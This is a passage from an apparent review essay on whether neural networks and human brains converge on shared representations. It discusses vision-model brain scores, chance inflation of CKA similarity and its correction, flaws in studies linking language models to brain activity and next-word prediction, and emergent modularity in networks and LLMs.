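In the most informative experiment, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of the same network, each on 10 million images of one kind: ordinary photographs, satellite images, or microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like. This comes close to the clean test that language models cannot provide, because nobody labelled the images and human eyes did not evolve to look at the Earth from orbit or at fluorescent cells. Some of what the early visual areas represent is apparently useful for seeing almost anything. A likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 seems reasonable for the narrow claim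 that the statistics of images push learners towards the same early visual features.

The same experiment is less encouraging about concepts. The network trained on photographs matched the brain best in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and in a frontal area. Raugel and colleagues leave open whether this was because photographs contain objects people know or because they share the colours and textures of everyday scenes. They also note that the pictures people saw in the scanner were more like the photographs than like the other training images. Whatever the reason, part of the match depends on learning from images like those that people see. An AI system that learned mainly from satellite data might represent edges and textures as we do but divide the world into different categories.

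Raugel and colleagues also found a parallel in the order of learning. DINOv3 came to resemble the sensory areas early in training and the prefrontal areas late. The areas it matched later also tended to expand more between infancy and adulthood, with a correlation of 0.88. This result is intriguing, but it rests on a small set of regions, and the timing correlated even more strongly, at 0.91, with distance from V1. Any property that changes steadily with distance from V1 would produce a similar correlation.

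### How chance inflates the scores

Two unrelated systems should score zero on a similarity measure, but they often score above zero on CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons, both of which make large models look more alike than they are.

One is width, the number of units in a layer. Suppose that two systems respond to n pictures with nothing but random numbers, averaging zero, and that each has d units. In each system's table, a picture's similarity to itself is about d, because it is a sum of d squares. Its similarity to another picture is a sum of d random products, which mostly cancel and leave something around √d. The n entries on the diagonal therefore contribute about n × d² to a table's sum of squares, and the roughly n² other entries contribute n² × d. When the two tables are multiplied together, only the diagonals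 line up, and they contribute n × d². So

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d).

With 1,024 pictures, two systems that have nothing in common would score about 0.11 with 128 units each, 0.50 with 1,024 units and 0.80 with 4,096. When the number of pictures (n) is much larger than the number of units (d), the formula is close to d/n, the rate that Gröger and colleagues derive. The chance score for mutual nearest neighbours does not depend on the number of units. It is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures.

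Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models should correspond, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the best score. Suppose each pair had an independent 1% chance of a misleadingly high score. Two four-layer models, with 16 pairs, would have a 15% chance of at least one such score, while two twelve-layer models, with 144 pairs, would have a 76% chance. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true inflation is smaller, but it still grows with depth. Since capable models tend to be both wide and deep, chance alone could make similarity appear to rise with capability.

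Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassign the captions to the pictures, recompute all the scores, pick the best pair of layers again, and repeat this many times. The score that only 5% of shuffles exceed becomes the new zero. If that threshold is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. For the six pictures in the earlier example, shuffling gives an average of 0.2 on both measures, so the CKA of 0.26 is hardly better than chance, while the neighbour score of 1 is far above it.

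Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' test on 204 pairs of vision and language models. Alignment measured by CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before correction and 0.45 after. When alignment was measured by mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, which holds that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them.

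Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, object that real representations are nothing like random numbers. They suggest that wide networks may really be more alike, because extra dimensions let them keep different attributes from interfering with one another. This is a fair objection to using the random-number calculation to explain the trend, but it is less of a problem for the correction, which shuffles the models' actual activity.

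### Does the correction undo the brain result?

Shen and colleagues' preprint uses the standard CKA formula and describes no correction for chance, but the critique affects their result less than it affects Huh and colleagues' picture-caption test. Shen and colleagues had scans from 24,980 picture presentations per person and capped representations at 4,096 dimensions. If all the presentations go into one table, the random-number formula gives a chance score of at most about 4,096/(24,980 + 4,096), or 0.14. The same formula gives 0.89 for the widest models in the picture-caption test, which had eight times as many dimensions as there were pictures.

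However, Shen and colleagues measured the similarity of two patterns with a function that falls off with distance, exp(−distance²/2σ²). If σ is small compared with the usual distance between patterns, each picture is similar only to itself, and any two tables of these similarities look alike. A shuffling test would show how much this matters.

Depth hardly biases the comparison, because Shen and colleagues compared all models at the same relative depth instead of searching for the best layer. They did select the best-matching brain regions, but they chose the same number for every model, so deep models gained no advantage. They also found that neighbour-based measures, which hold up under Gröger and colleagues' correction, ranked the models in much the same order as CKA. The correction would probably lower the similarity scores more than it would weaken their correlation with performance.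 Controlling for model size weakens the evidence more than this correction does.

### Agreement on broad categories

Neighbour scores are local and ignore distances, while CKA is global and uses them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by using a global counterpart to neighbour lists. For each model, it joins all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models' trees share. After correction for chance, shared links rose with capability just as shared neighbours did, so the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods.

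You et al. then also required the shared links to have similar lengths. At one setting, a link whose two lengths differed by about 10% counted for 37% of its full value. Agreement fell to 39% of its original level for neighbours and 35% for the trees. With a requirement ten times stricter, it fell below 6% for both. So models may agree that a cat is more like a dog than like a bus without agreeing on how much more.

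Bangachev and colleagues explain this by proposing that a network represents each thing as a sum of directions, one for each of its attributes, such as having fur or having wheels, and that networks weight these attributes differently. Two things that share most of their attributes end up close together under almost any weighting, but the exact distance depends on the weights. The account also includes noise from limited training data. Consistent with this, they found that models agree more about common words than about rare ones.

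Even agreement about neighbours is coarse. Koepke and colleagues point out that in a set of only 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a set of millions, a vision model's nearest match to a photograph of a car may be another car in the same pose, while a language model's is a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the set from 1,024 to 15 million, the score for one vision model and one language model dropped from 0.135 to 0.008, or from 1.35 shared neighbours out of ten to 0.08. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept agreeing as the set grew, so the measure alone doesn't explain the drop.

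Agreement held steady when Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the set as neighbours, so that the number of neighbours grew with the set. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. The gap doesn't seem to be closing, since the original upward trend levelled off when Koepke and colleagues added newer language models.

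Brain scans cannot yet test finer agreement. In the scans that Shen and colleagues used, each volunteer saw at most 10,000 different pictures, a tiny number compared with 15 million. Photographs of everyday scenes are also a poor test of abstract concepts. A model may group cats with dogs as people do but still differ from them on what separates persuasion from manipulation.

*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse pattern in networks trained on EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up on the scalp. The recordings came from six people watching three hours of a television series. Networks that captured more of the standard features of EEG were also more similar to language models on CKA, but not consistently so on mutual nearest neighbours. The researchers used a stricter control for chance than ordinary shuffling. Brain activity and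 television both change gradually, so neighbouring moments resemble each other in any recording. The researchers therefore shifted one recording in time against the other, which preserves this smoothness and breaks only the link between them. With 14 networks and six people, the study is too small to overturn the picture-caption results, but it is a reason not to assume that the same rule holds for brains.

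### Untrained networks and other people's brains

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, the opposite of what we should see if similarity came from learning about the world. They gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 models and to untrained versions with random weights. The untrained versions had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained models.

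Usama and Chang used plain CKA with fewer than a thousand problems, so the models' width probably inflated both figures. But untrained models also scored higher than trained ones on mutual nearest neighbours (0.592 versus 0.435), where the chance score is below 0.01. Their explanation is that transformers start out alike because they share a design, and become less alike in training as each develops its own specialised circuits.

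Trained models may still have learned something in common despite this result. Untrained networks may group problems by similar wording or length, while trained ones group them by similar content, and a single score cannot distinguish the two. The result does confirm the need for an untrained baseline. The vision results hold up better against that baseline, since training tripled DINOv3's brain score.

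Usama and Chang also found that the trained models were much more alike in the layers before a model's answer became detectable than in later layers (CKA of 0.875 versus 0.274). The models took in a problem in similar ways and then processed it differently, which is evidence against the hope that shared concepts will lead to shared conclusions.

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) compared brains with each other, testing whether eight people's representations have the same shape. Each person had seen a different set of photographs. For each person, the researchers built a space of brain responses in which repeated viewings of a photograph landed close together. They then rotated one person's space to fit another's using only the overall arrangement of the points, without knowing which responses belonged to the same picture.

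The researchers tested the fit on 515 other photographs that everyone had seen. The method took one person's response to a photograph and ranked the other person's 515 responses by how closely they matched it. The response to the same photograph came first 78% of the time and had an average rank of 2.7, compared with 258 by chance. Rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the method could work only if the distances in different brains agree at least roughly. People share genes, anatomy and a visual world, so their agreement is not convergence by separate routes, but it sets a standard for models. When the researchers used DINOv2, an earlier relative of DINOv3, as the intermediary between two brains, the average rank was 7. With a small language model, it was 7.9. Both models evidently capture much of what human brains have in common, though less than the brains' own geometry does.

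Shen and colleagues report that their top language models reached the noise ceiling, the best score that the noise in the scans allows, in 88% of brain regions. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling et al. (2026) used a different test for vision models. Each region of one person's brain resembles the regions of another person's brain to different degrees, and they tested whether the models reproduce this pattern. Models with nearly the same score for a single region scored very differently on this test. Höfling et al. argue that ordinary scores may be enough for choosing a model that predicts brain activity, but that claiming a model computes as the brain does requires stronger evidence.

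## Do language models process language as the brain does?

A language model's internal activity predicts some of the brain activity of someone reading or hearing the same text. In 2021 and 2022, two prominent studies presented this as evidence that brains and language models both work by predicting the next word. Later work has weakened that conclusion. Some of the early results depended on a flawed way of dividing the data, and simple properties of words and sentences account for much of the match that remains. There is good evidence that models and brains represent some of the same features of language, but little evidence that they compute those features in the same way.

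### How researchers score a language model

Researchers record brain activity while people read or listen, run the same text through the model, and save the activity of each layer. An fMRI scanner typically takes an image every two seconds. Several words can go by in that time, so researchers average or add up the model's vectors for those words, or keep only the last one. Blood flow peaks about six seconds after a word, so they also allow for that delay. Then they fit a linear map on part of the recordings and test its predictions on the rest, as in the vision studies. Many researchers look only at the language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words.

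Researchers often divide the score by the noise ceiling, which they estimate by predicting one person's brain activity from other people's. Suppose the model's predictions correlate at 0.20 with a person's brain activity, and predictions from other people's brains correlate at 0.25. The normalized score is then 0.20/0.25 = 80%. A normalized score of 100% means only that the model predicts a brain about as well as other brains do, which in noisy data may not be very well.

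### The case for next-word prediction

The best-known study is *The neural architecture of language* (2021), by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) describes its main results. Schrimpf's team tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a version of GPT-2 with about 1.5 billion weights, did best, reaching 100% of the noise ceiling on one set. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to have higher brain scores. The team concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language. Even untrained transformers scored surprisingly well, which the team took as a sign that the architecture itself is brain-like.

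In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Ariel Goldstein and colleagues looked for signs that the brain predicts upcoming words. They found that electrical activity in the brain carried information about a word before the listener heard it, even after they removed the information that simple word statistics could supply. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (2023), Caucheteux, Gramfort and King studied 304 people listening to short stories. They argue that the brain continuously predicts over several timescales at once, whereas language models learn to predict only nearby words.

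If brains and language models both used next-word prediction, it would be an impressive case of convergence. Engineers had a practical reason to choose this task, since almost any text can serve as training data without labelling. That reason doesn't depend on how the brain works, so copying the brain would not explain the match.

### What else produces the score

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the recordings that Schrimpf's team had used. They focused on a dataset in which people read short passages one sentence at a time, with one brain image per sentence. The dataset combines two experiments, one in which nine people read 384 sentences and another in which six people read 243.

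Schrimpf's team had split the sentences at random, so the second sentence of a passage might help fit the map while the third helped test it. Neighbouring moments in a brain recording resemble each other anyway, so with this split a model can score well just by giving neighbouring sentences similar representations. Feghhi and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that contained no language and simply gave similar numbers to neighbouring sentences in a passage and unrelated numbers to sentences in different passages. With random splitting, it predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did.

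Feghhi and colleagues then kept each passage whole, using it for either fitting or testing. The wordless model's score necessarily fell to zero, while GPT2-XL still explained 3% to 4% of the variation in brain activity. They then measured how much of this simpler features could also explain. Suppose GPT2-XL explains 3% of the variation by itself, the simple features explain 2.5%, and the two together explain 3.1%. GPT2-XL then adds 0.6 percentage points, which is a fifth of its own 3%, so the simple features account for the other 80%. The table shows the share that simple features accounted for as Feghhi and colleagues added one kind after another.

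| Features included | Share of GPT2-XL's result, first experiment | Share of GPT2-XL's result, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means an animal or a computer device. Most of GPT2-XL's score therefore came from information that hardly depends on how words combine into sentences.

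Sentence length and position accounted for 98% of an untrained GPT2-XL's score in one experiment and all of it in the other. The network's vectors reflect both without any training. Its random weights give each word's vector a slightly positive average, so the vectors of a longer sentence add up to a larger total. The network also adds a different vector at each position in the text, which makes the vectors for sentences at the same position similar. The untrained network's score is therefore no evidence that the transformer architecture is brain-like.

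Hadidi and colleagues later extended the analysis to 45 models and all three datasets. When they kept passages, sentences and stories whole, the correlation between next-word prediction and brain scores disappeared among models that use context. It reappeared only when they included static embeddings, which do poorly on both measures. Models trained to predict the next word also lost their advantage over models trained to fill in missing words. Simple features accounted for more than 80% of GPT2-XL's result in every dataset.

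These three datasets are small, with ten, five and five people. Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who reviewed an earlier draft, agrees about the flaw but warns readers not to dismiss the whole field because of it (*Open reviews*, 2025). Hadidi and colleagues give the same warning. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had split the data at random. Nastase points to a study with fMRI scans of 100 people and magnetic recordings of 95, in which models that were better at predicting the next word did have higher brain scores.

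Simple features can also overlap with language processing. In one of the three datasets, activity at many electrodes climbs from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence. A count of the words predicts this climb well, even though the climb is part of understanding the sentence. We can't use these datasets to separate the explanations, so we can't conclude that 80% of the match has nothing to do with language.

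### Prediction or good features?

Even in better data, a correlation between next-word prediction and brain scores may not mean that the brain predicts words. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) used scans of five people who had each listened to about five hours of stories. They compared 97 representations from language models, translation models, word embeddings and programs that label grammar. Representations that predicted the next word better tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.85), which confirms the earlier finding.

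They then measured how well each representation could predict the other 96, as a measure of how generally useful its features were, and this had a correlation of 0.86 with brain scores. Finally, they measured how well each could predict the internal activity of a model that translates English into German, which had a correlation of 0.78 with brain scores. The reasoning that supports next-word prediction would also imply that the brain understands English by translating it into German, although none of the five people spoke German fluently. A simpler explanation is that a representation rich in information about language does well at all these tasks. If so, we should expect a high correlation whether or not the brain predicts words, so the correlation's likelihood ratio for the prediction theory is close to 1.

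Antonello and Huth also compared layers within GPT-2. The last layers are the best at predicting the next word, but brain scores peaked 60% to 80% of the way through the network and then fell. In the 12-layer version, the last layer explained nothing in the brain that the ninth did not. If some brain area represented a prediction of the next word, we might expect the last layer to add something there.

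Defenders of the theory can reply that the brain predicts meanings instead of words, or that it learns language by predicting but represents other things. Antonello and Huth find this plausible but too vague to test. They object to using brain scores as evidence for prediction in the brain, but they don't regard their results as evidence against it. Prediction in the brain also has independent support from experiments on electrical responses to surprising words.

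The activity that Goldstein's team found before a word began is harder to explain in this way. But *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) discusses work by Schönmann and colleagues suggesting that the statistics of language could produce the effect. Because "never" so often follows "better late than", a vector for "never" contains information about the words before it. The vector can therefore help predict the brain's response to those words even if the brain has predicted nothing.

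In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction account using brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They always tested on a complete section of the recording. Their main model was a multilingual version of BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing words. It predicted activity in many of the same brain areas in all three languages.

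But the brain scores did not track how well the model predicted words. Its predictions improved from layer to layer, with a sharp gain at the end, while its brain scores fell and then rose. Static word embeddings did at least as well overall as the model's contextual representations. Context still added something, since in 46 of 416 brain regions BERT's last layer explained activity that its context-free input layer could not.

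This is good evidence that word meanings account for much of the match, but weaker evidence about next-word prediction. BERT predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it, whereas a listener has heard only the words before it. The researchers also gave the model one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, from a story with fairly simple grammar. Context might have contributed more with a longer or more ambiguous text.

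### Training a model to mismatch the brain

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested whether language models need brain-like representations by removing them. They further trained versions of BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion weights to match brain scans less well but still predict words.

The researchers gave each model an extra output and trained that output to predict a person's brain scan from the model's activity. They adjusted the model's own weights in the opposite direction from usual, changing each weight w to w + η ∂E/∂w, where E is the extra output's error and η is the learning rate. This made the model's activity less useful for predicting the scan. At the same time, they kept training the model to predict words. Control models went through the same procedure with the scans in a scrambled order, so there was no real link between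 text and brain to remove.

Merlin and Toneva then compared the models on more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. Overall, the mismatched models did worse than the controls, although both predicted words about equally well. The difference was statistically significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with one set of scans. With the other set, where the procedure had removed less of the match, the results were inconsistent. Models trained to match the brain more closely beat the controls in every setting, but didn't always beat the original models.

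Merlin and Toneva conclude that a language model needs its match with the brain to be good at language. Their experiment is better evidence than a correlation, but it fits the "good features" explanation equally well. The 200 tests measured whether a simple classifier could read linguistic information, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activity. If the brain also represents such information, then deleting whatever predicts brain activity will delete some of it, and the classifiers will do worse. As a further control, researchers could remove the same amount of linguistic information from a model, but only information that doesn't help predict brain activity. If the model lost less of its ability than in the original experiment, brain-likeness would matter in itself.

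The result counts against next-word prediction as the source of the match, because two sets of models predicted words about equally well but matched the brain to different degrees.

### A stricter test

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a much higher standard, called L-PACT. It consists of four tests:

- The model must predict new brain activity better than simple features do, and better than scrambled or random substitutes for the model's own activity.
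- Its pattern of scores across the brain must resemble the pattern obtained by comparing brain recordings with one another.
- Removing one kind of information from the model, such as sentence boundaries, must specifically harm the predictions that depend on it.
- Its scores must be high enough relative to the agreement between brain recordings.

None of the 146 results passed any of the four tests. Jia also checked whether the tests could detect a real match. Artificial data with a planted signal passed all four. A brain recording used in place of the model passed the second test in one dataset but not in another.

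Jia's negative result is weaker than it sounds. Jia worked from already processed recordings and saved model activity, so any fault in that processing carries over. One dataset supplied 134 of the 146 results, and the largest model had only 1.7 billion weights. More worryingly, even before Jia applied any controls, only 35 of 414 comparisons had a positive correlation with brain activity. Other researchers regularly find positive correlations in recordings of this kind, so the processed data may be faulty.

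The first test is also very hard to pass because it compares the model with the best of at least eight substitutes. A model that was no better than eight equally noisy substitutes would come first only one time in nine, and a slightly better model would still usually lose. Some of the substitutes also contain real information about language. One only swaps the labels of the model's layers, and Yang and colleagues found that different layers often match the brain about equally well. Jia acknowledges that strict controls can hide some real effects. L-PACT usefully describes what strong evidence would look like, but its result should only slightly reduce confidence that a match exists.

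Other evidence makes it unlikely that the match is entirely an artefact. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the match remained after reducing the number of dimensions and changing the similarity measure, and that it was specific to models trained on human language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a more demanding experiment by Greta Tuckute and colleagues, who used a GPT-based model to choose sentences that it predicted would strongly activate or suppress the language network. The sentences had the predicted effects in new participants. A model that had only fitted quirks of the original recordings would probably have failed. The brain's response depended mainly on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was, but this does not show that the brain calculates the next word as a language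 model does.

### Do larger models outgrow the match?

If language models kept becoming more brain-like as they improved, today's match might be an early stage of a longer convergence. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that similarity to the brain tends to rise with a model's size and performance. One of these studies found that similarity rises with the logarithm of size, so going from 10 billion to 100 billion weights would add only as much similarity as going from 1 billion to 10 billion.

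As with CKA, part of the rise may come from larger models being wider, which gives the linear map more inputs. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study by Lin and colleagues that compared trained models with untrained models of the same size and shape. After this correction, larger models matched the brain no better than smaller ones, and the contribution of training may even have shrunk as models grew.

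Another study in the review, by Hosseini and colleagues, found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. This would suggest that training on more words barely improves the match. However, Hadidi and colleagues point out that the study split its data at random, and that with random splits their wordless model scores about as well as a fully trained GPT2-XL.

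AlKhamissi and colleagues addressed this question in a 2025 paper, *From language to cognition: How LLMs outgrow the human language network*. According to Mordechai Rorvig's report *language models resemble more than just language cortex*, they found that the correlation between models and the language network changes significantly during training.

It would make sense for models to outgrow the language network, because that network does only part of what people do with language. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues distinguish formal competence, or knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from the ability to use language to get things done. The language network handles the rules and patterns, and other parts of the brain do much of the rest. Once a model has mastered grammar and word meanings, it may improve mainly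 at reasoning and knowledge of the world, which would do little to make it more like the language network.

*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* looked for patterns in the brain responses that language models explained badly, and found two main themes: social and emotional understanding, and common sense about physical objects. Training GPT2-XL further on these subjects improved its match with the brain. So a model could keep becoming more like the brain in other respects after it stopped becoming more like the language network. A plateau in language brain scores would not mean that language models had stopped improving.

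### Shared features or shared computation?

A linear map can show that a language model's activity contains information about the brain's activity, but not how either system produced that information. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that researchers currently have no criterion for telling whether a language model and the brain share a mechanism or are only superficially correlated.

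The evidence supports the claim that language models and brains both represent what words mean and, to a lesser extent, how words combine. Mahowald and colleagues say roughly the same, describing "at least some correspondence" between the two sets of representations, though not a one-to-one match. These shared features are weaker evidence of convergence than the vision results from satellite and microscope images, because language models learned their features from sentences that human brains produced. A likelihood ratio of about 1.5 seems reasonable for the hypothesis that anything that masters language must represent it this way.

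For the stronger claim that brains and language models both work by predicting the next word, the ratio should be barely above 1. Better evidence would have to be about the steps of the computation. For example, if both systems resolved an ambiguous sentence through the same steps in the same order, and disrupting the same step in each led to the same misreadings, a shared method would become much more likely. *Back to the Feature* begins to look for this kind of evidence by examining which dimensions of a model's activity contribute to the match, instead of reducing them all to a single score.

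## Does training produce brain-like modules?

Ordinary training can divide a network's work among groups of neurons, and in large language models the division partly matches the one neuroscientists have mapped in the human brain. But these groups are mixed together in the same layers, unlike the brain's separate areas, and they overlap. The parts that engineers build into models, such as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, resemble brain areas even less.

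### Connections and jobs

A network can be modular in two senses. It has structural modularity if its neurons form groups with many connections within each group and few between them. It has functional specialisation if different groups do different jobs. Neuroscientists study structure by mapping connections, and function by recording activity or seeing which abilities people lose after a brain injury.

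The usual measure of structural modularity is a score called Q. For each group, Q takes the fraction of the network's connections that lie inside the group and subtracts the fraction we should expect if the connections were shuffled and every neuron kept as many as before:

Q = Σ [L/M − (D/2M)²].

Here M is the number of connections in the whole network, L is the number inside the group, and D is the number of connection ends attached to the group's neurons. For example, two triangles of neurons joined by one connection have seven connections in total, so M = 7. If each triangle is a group, each has L = 3 and D = 7, because two of its neurons have two connections and the third has three. Each triangle therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.179, and Q is about 0.36. Removing the joining connection raises Q to 0.5, the maximum for two equal groups.

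A high Q does not guarantee specialisation. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small networks from two modules of 25 neurons, with dense connections inside each module and a fraction p of the possible connections between them. For these networks, Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)). Each module received a picture of a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. In an ideal division of labour, each module would recognise its own digit and pass on a single bit, indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

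Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways, one of which was to disable a module and check how much this impaired recognition of each digit. Even when Q was above 0.4, the modules were only weakly specialised. At Q = 0.4, p is about 11%, which still leaves about 70 connections in each direction to carry one bit. Specialisation rose sharply only when Q was close to its maximum. It also depended on the digits varying independently, and was stronger when neurons or connections were scarce.

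These are toy networks, so the result is a counterexample, not a general law. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* similarly concludes from theory that engineers can build modules into a network but can't guarantee that the modules will specialise. An AI system with brain-like wiring might therefore divide its work quite differently from a brain.

### Three possible causes

Researchers have proposed several reasons why modules arise. Three of them come up often, and they don't all apply to AI.

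One is that goals change while their subtasks stay the same. For example, a network might first have to detect whether inputs X and Y differ *and* inputs Z and W differ, and later whether *either* pair differs. Both goals require the same two comparisons. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used goals like these to evolve networks of logic gates, making random changes and keeping the networks that performed best. As *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* recounts, simulations with a constant goal usually produced non-modular networks, and even networks that started out modular soon lost their modules. When the goals kept changing, the networks evolved a module for each subtask, and after each change evolution quickly rewired the connections between modules. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues,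 2009) reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

The effect is not universal. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* alternated the targets for simulated gene networks and found no increase in modularity at any setting. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes a different trigger, the need to learn a new pattern of activity without losing an old one. In simulations for *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, gene networks evolved to produce one pattern and then had to produce a second as well. Their average modularity, measured by a rescaled Q that can exceed 1, rose from −0.16 to 2.46. This trigger seems closer to language model training, where the goal of predicting the next word stays constant but achieving it takes many different skills.

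A second possible cause is the cost of long connections. Wiring takes up space and energy in a brain, so evolution favours short connections, which tend to join neighbouring neurons into clusters. To imitate this, researchers give each artificial neuron a position and penalise long connections during training. In the simplest version, training minimises

E + γ Σ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ,

where E is the error on the task, wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and γ sets the size of the penalty. A connection between neurons ten units apart then costs ten times as much as an equally strong one between neurons one unit apart. In 2023 Jascha Achterberg and colleagues trained networks of 100 neurons with a distance penalty, and the networks became modular. But Béna and Goodman point out that such studies have needed an additional penalty or optimisation technique, so the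 cost of wiring may not be enough by itself.

*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* went further by arranging a network's units like the regions of a real brain. Only networks with the correct spatial layout predicted people's fMRI activity. This is good evidence that geometry shapes brain activity, but poor evidence of convergence, because the researchers copied the geometry from the brain. An ordinary language model's software has no comparable penalty on distance. If brains are modular mainly because of wiring costs, we have little reason to expect the same modules in AI.

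The third possible cause is interference, which does apply to AI. If the same neurons serve two very different tasks, learning one can damage the other. In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues studied this with faces and objects, which the human brain processes in partly separate areas. *A tale of two lexica* describes how they trained two networks with the same design, one on faces and the other on objects. Each did worse than the other on the other's task, so the features that suit one task evidently do not suit the other. When Dobs and colleagues trained a single network on both tasks, it split into two subnetworks, according to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), although nothing in the design required the split.

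In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues found something similar in recurrent networks trained on 20 cognitive tasks. These networks developed groups of neurons that were each active in only one task. Networks don't separate every task, though. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* examined 20 networks, each trained on five choice tasks. Four of the tasks used largely the same patterns of activity. Only the fifth, which presented the options one after another and therefore required memory, had a clearly separate pattern. Interference seems to make networks use separate neurons for tasks with different demands and shared neurons for similar tasks.

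### Language units in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for a language network in language models with the test neuroscientists use on people. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, all twelve words long. They selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the made-up words, then disabled those units.

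Given "The quick brown fox", the intact models continued "jumps over the lazy dog". With its language units disabled, one version of Mistral-7B continued "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", while disabling an equal number of random units did not change the intact model's continuation. On average across ten models, disabling 0.125% of the units lowered scores on three language benchmarks. Like the brain's language areas, the selected units responded more to ordinary language than to equations or computer code.

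The same approach worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for social units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Disabling the selected units had the expected specific effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for social understanding. The models may have lacked such units, or the tests may have missed them. The social test used only ten stories of each kind. No model had more than 13 billion weights.

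The parallel with the brain also fails in one important respect, the separation of language from other abilities. People with damage confined to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that this separation is "not evident in LLMs", because a model that cannot understand a written question cannot answer it. Co-author Martin Schrimpf was more hopeful in an interview with Peterse (2025), saying that everything except language could probably still work well, but that the team had not tested this.

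Han and colleagues tested it in six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different brain networks: language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came with a slightly altered version that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, the researchers calculated

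(activity on the original − activity on the altered version) × ∂S/∂z,

where z is the neuron's activity and S measures the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the change and the answer depends on its response.

The researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by shared neurons alone nearly recovered the four domains. The researchers then replaced the activity of each task's top neurons with their activity on the altered problem, and measured how much accuracy fell on other tasks.

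| Neurons disrupted | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

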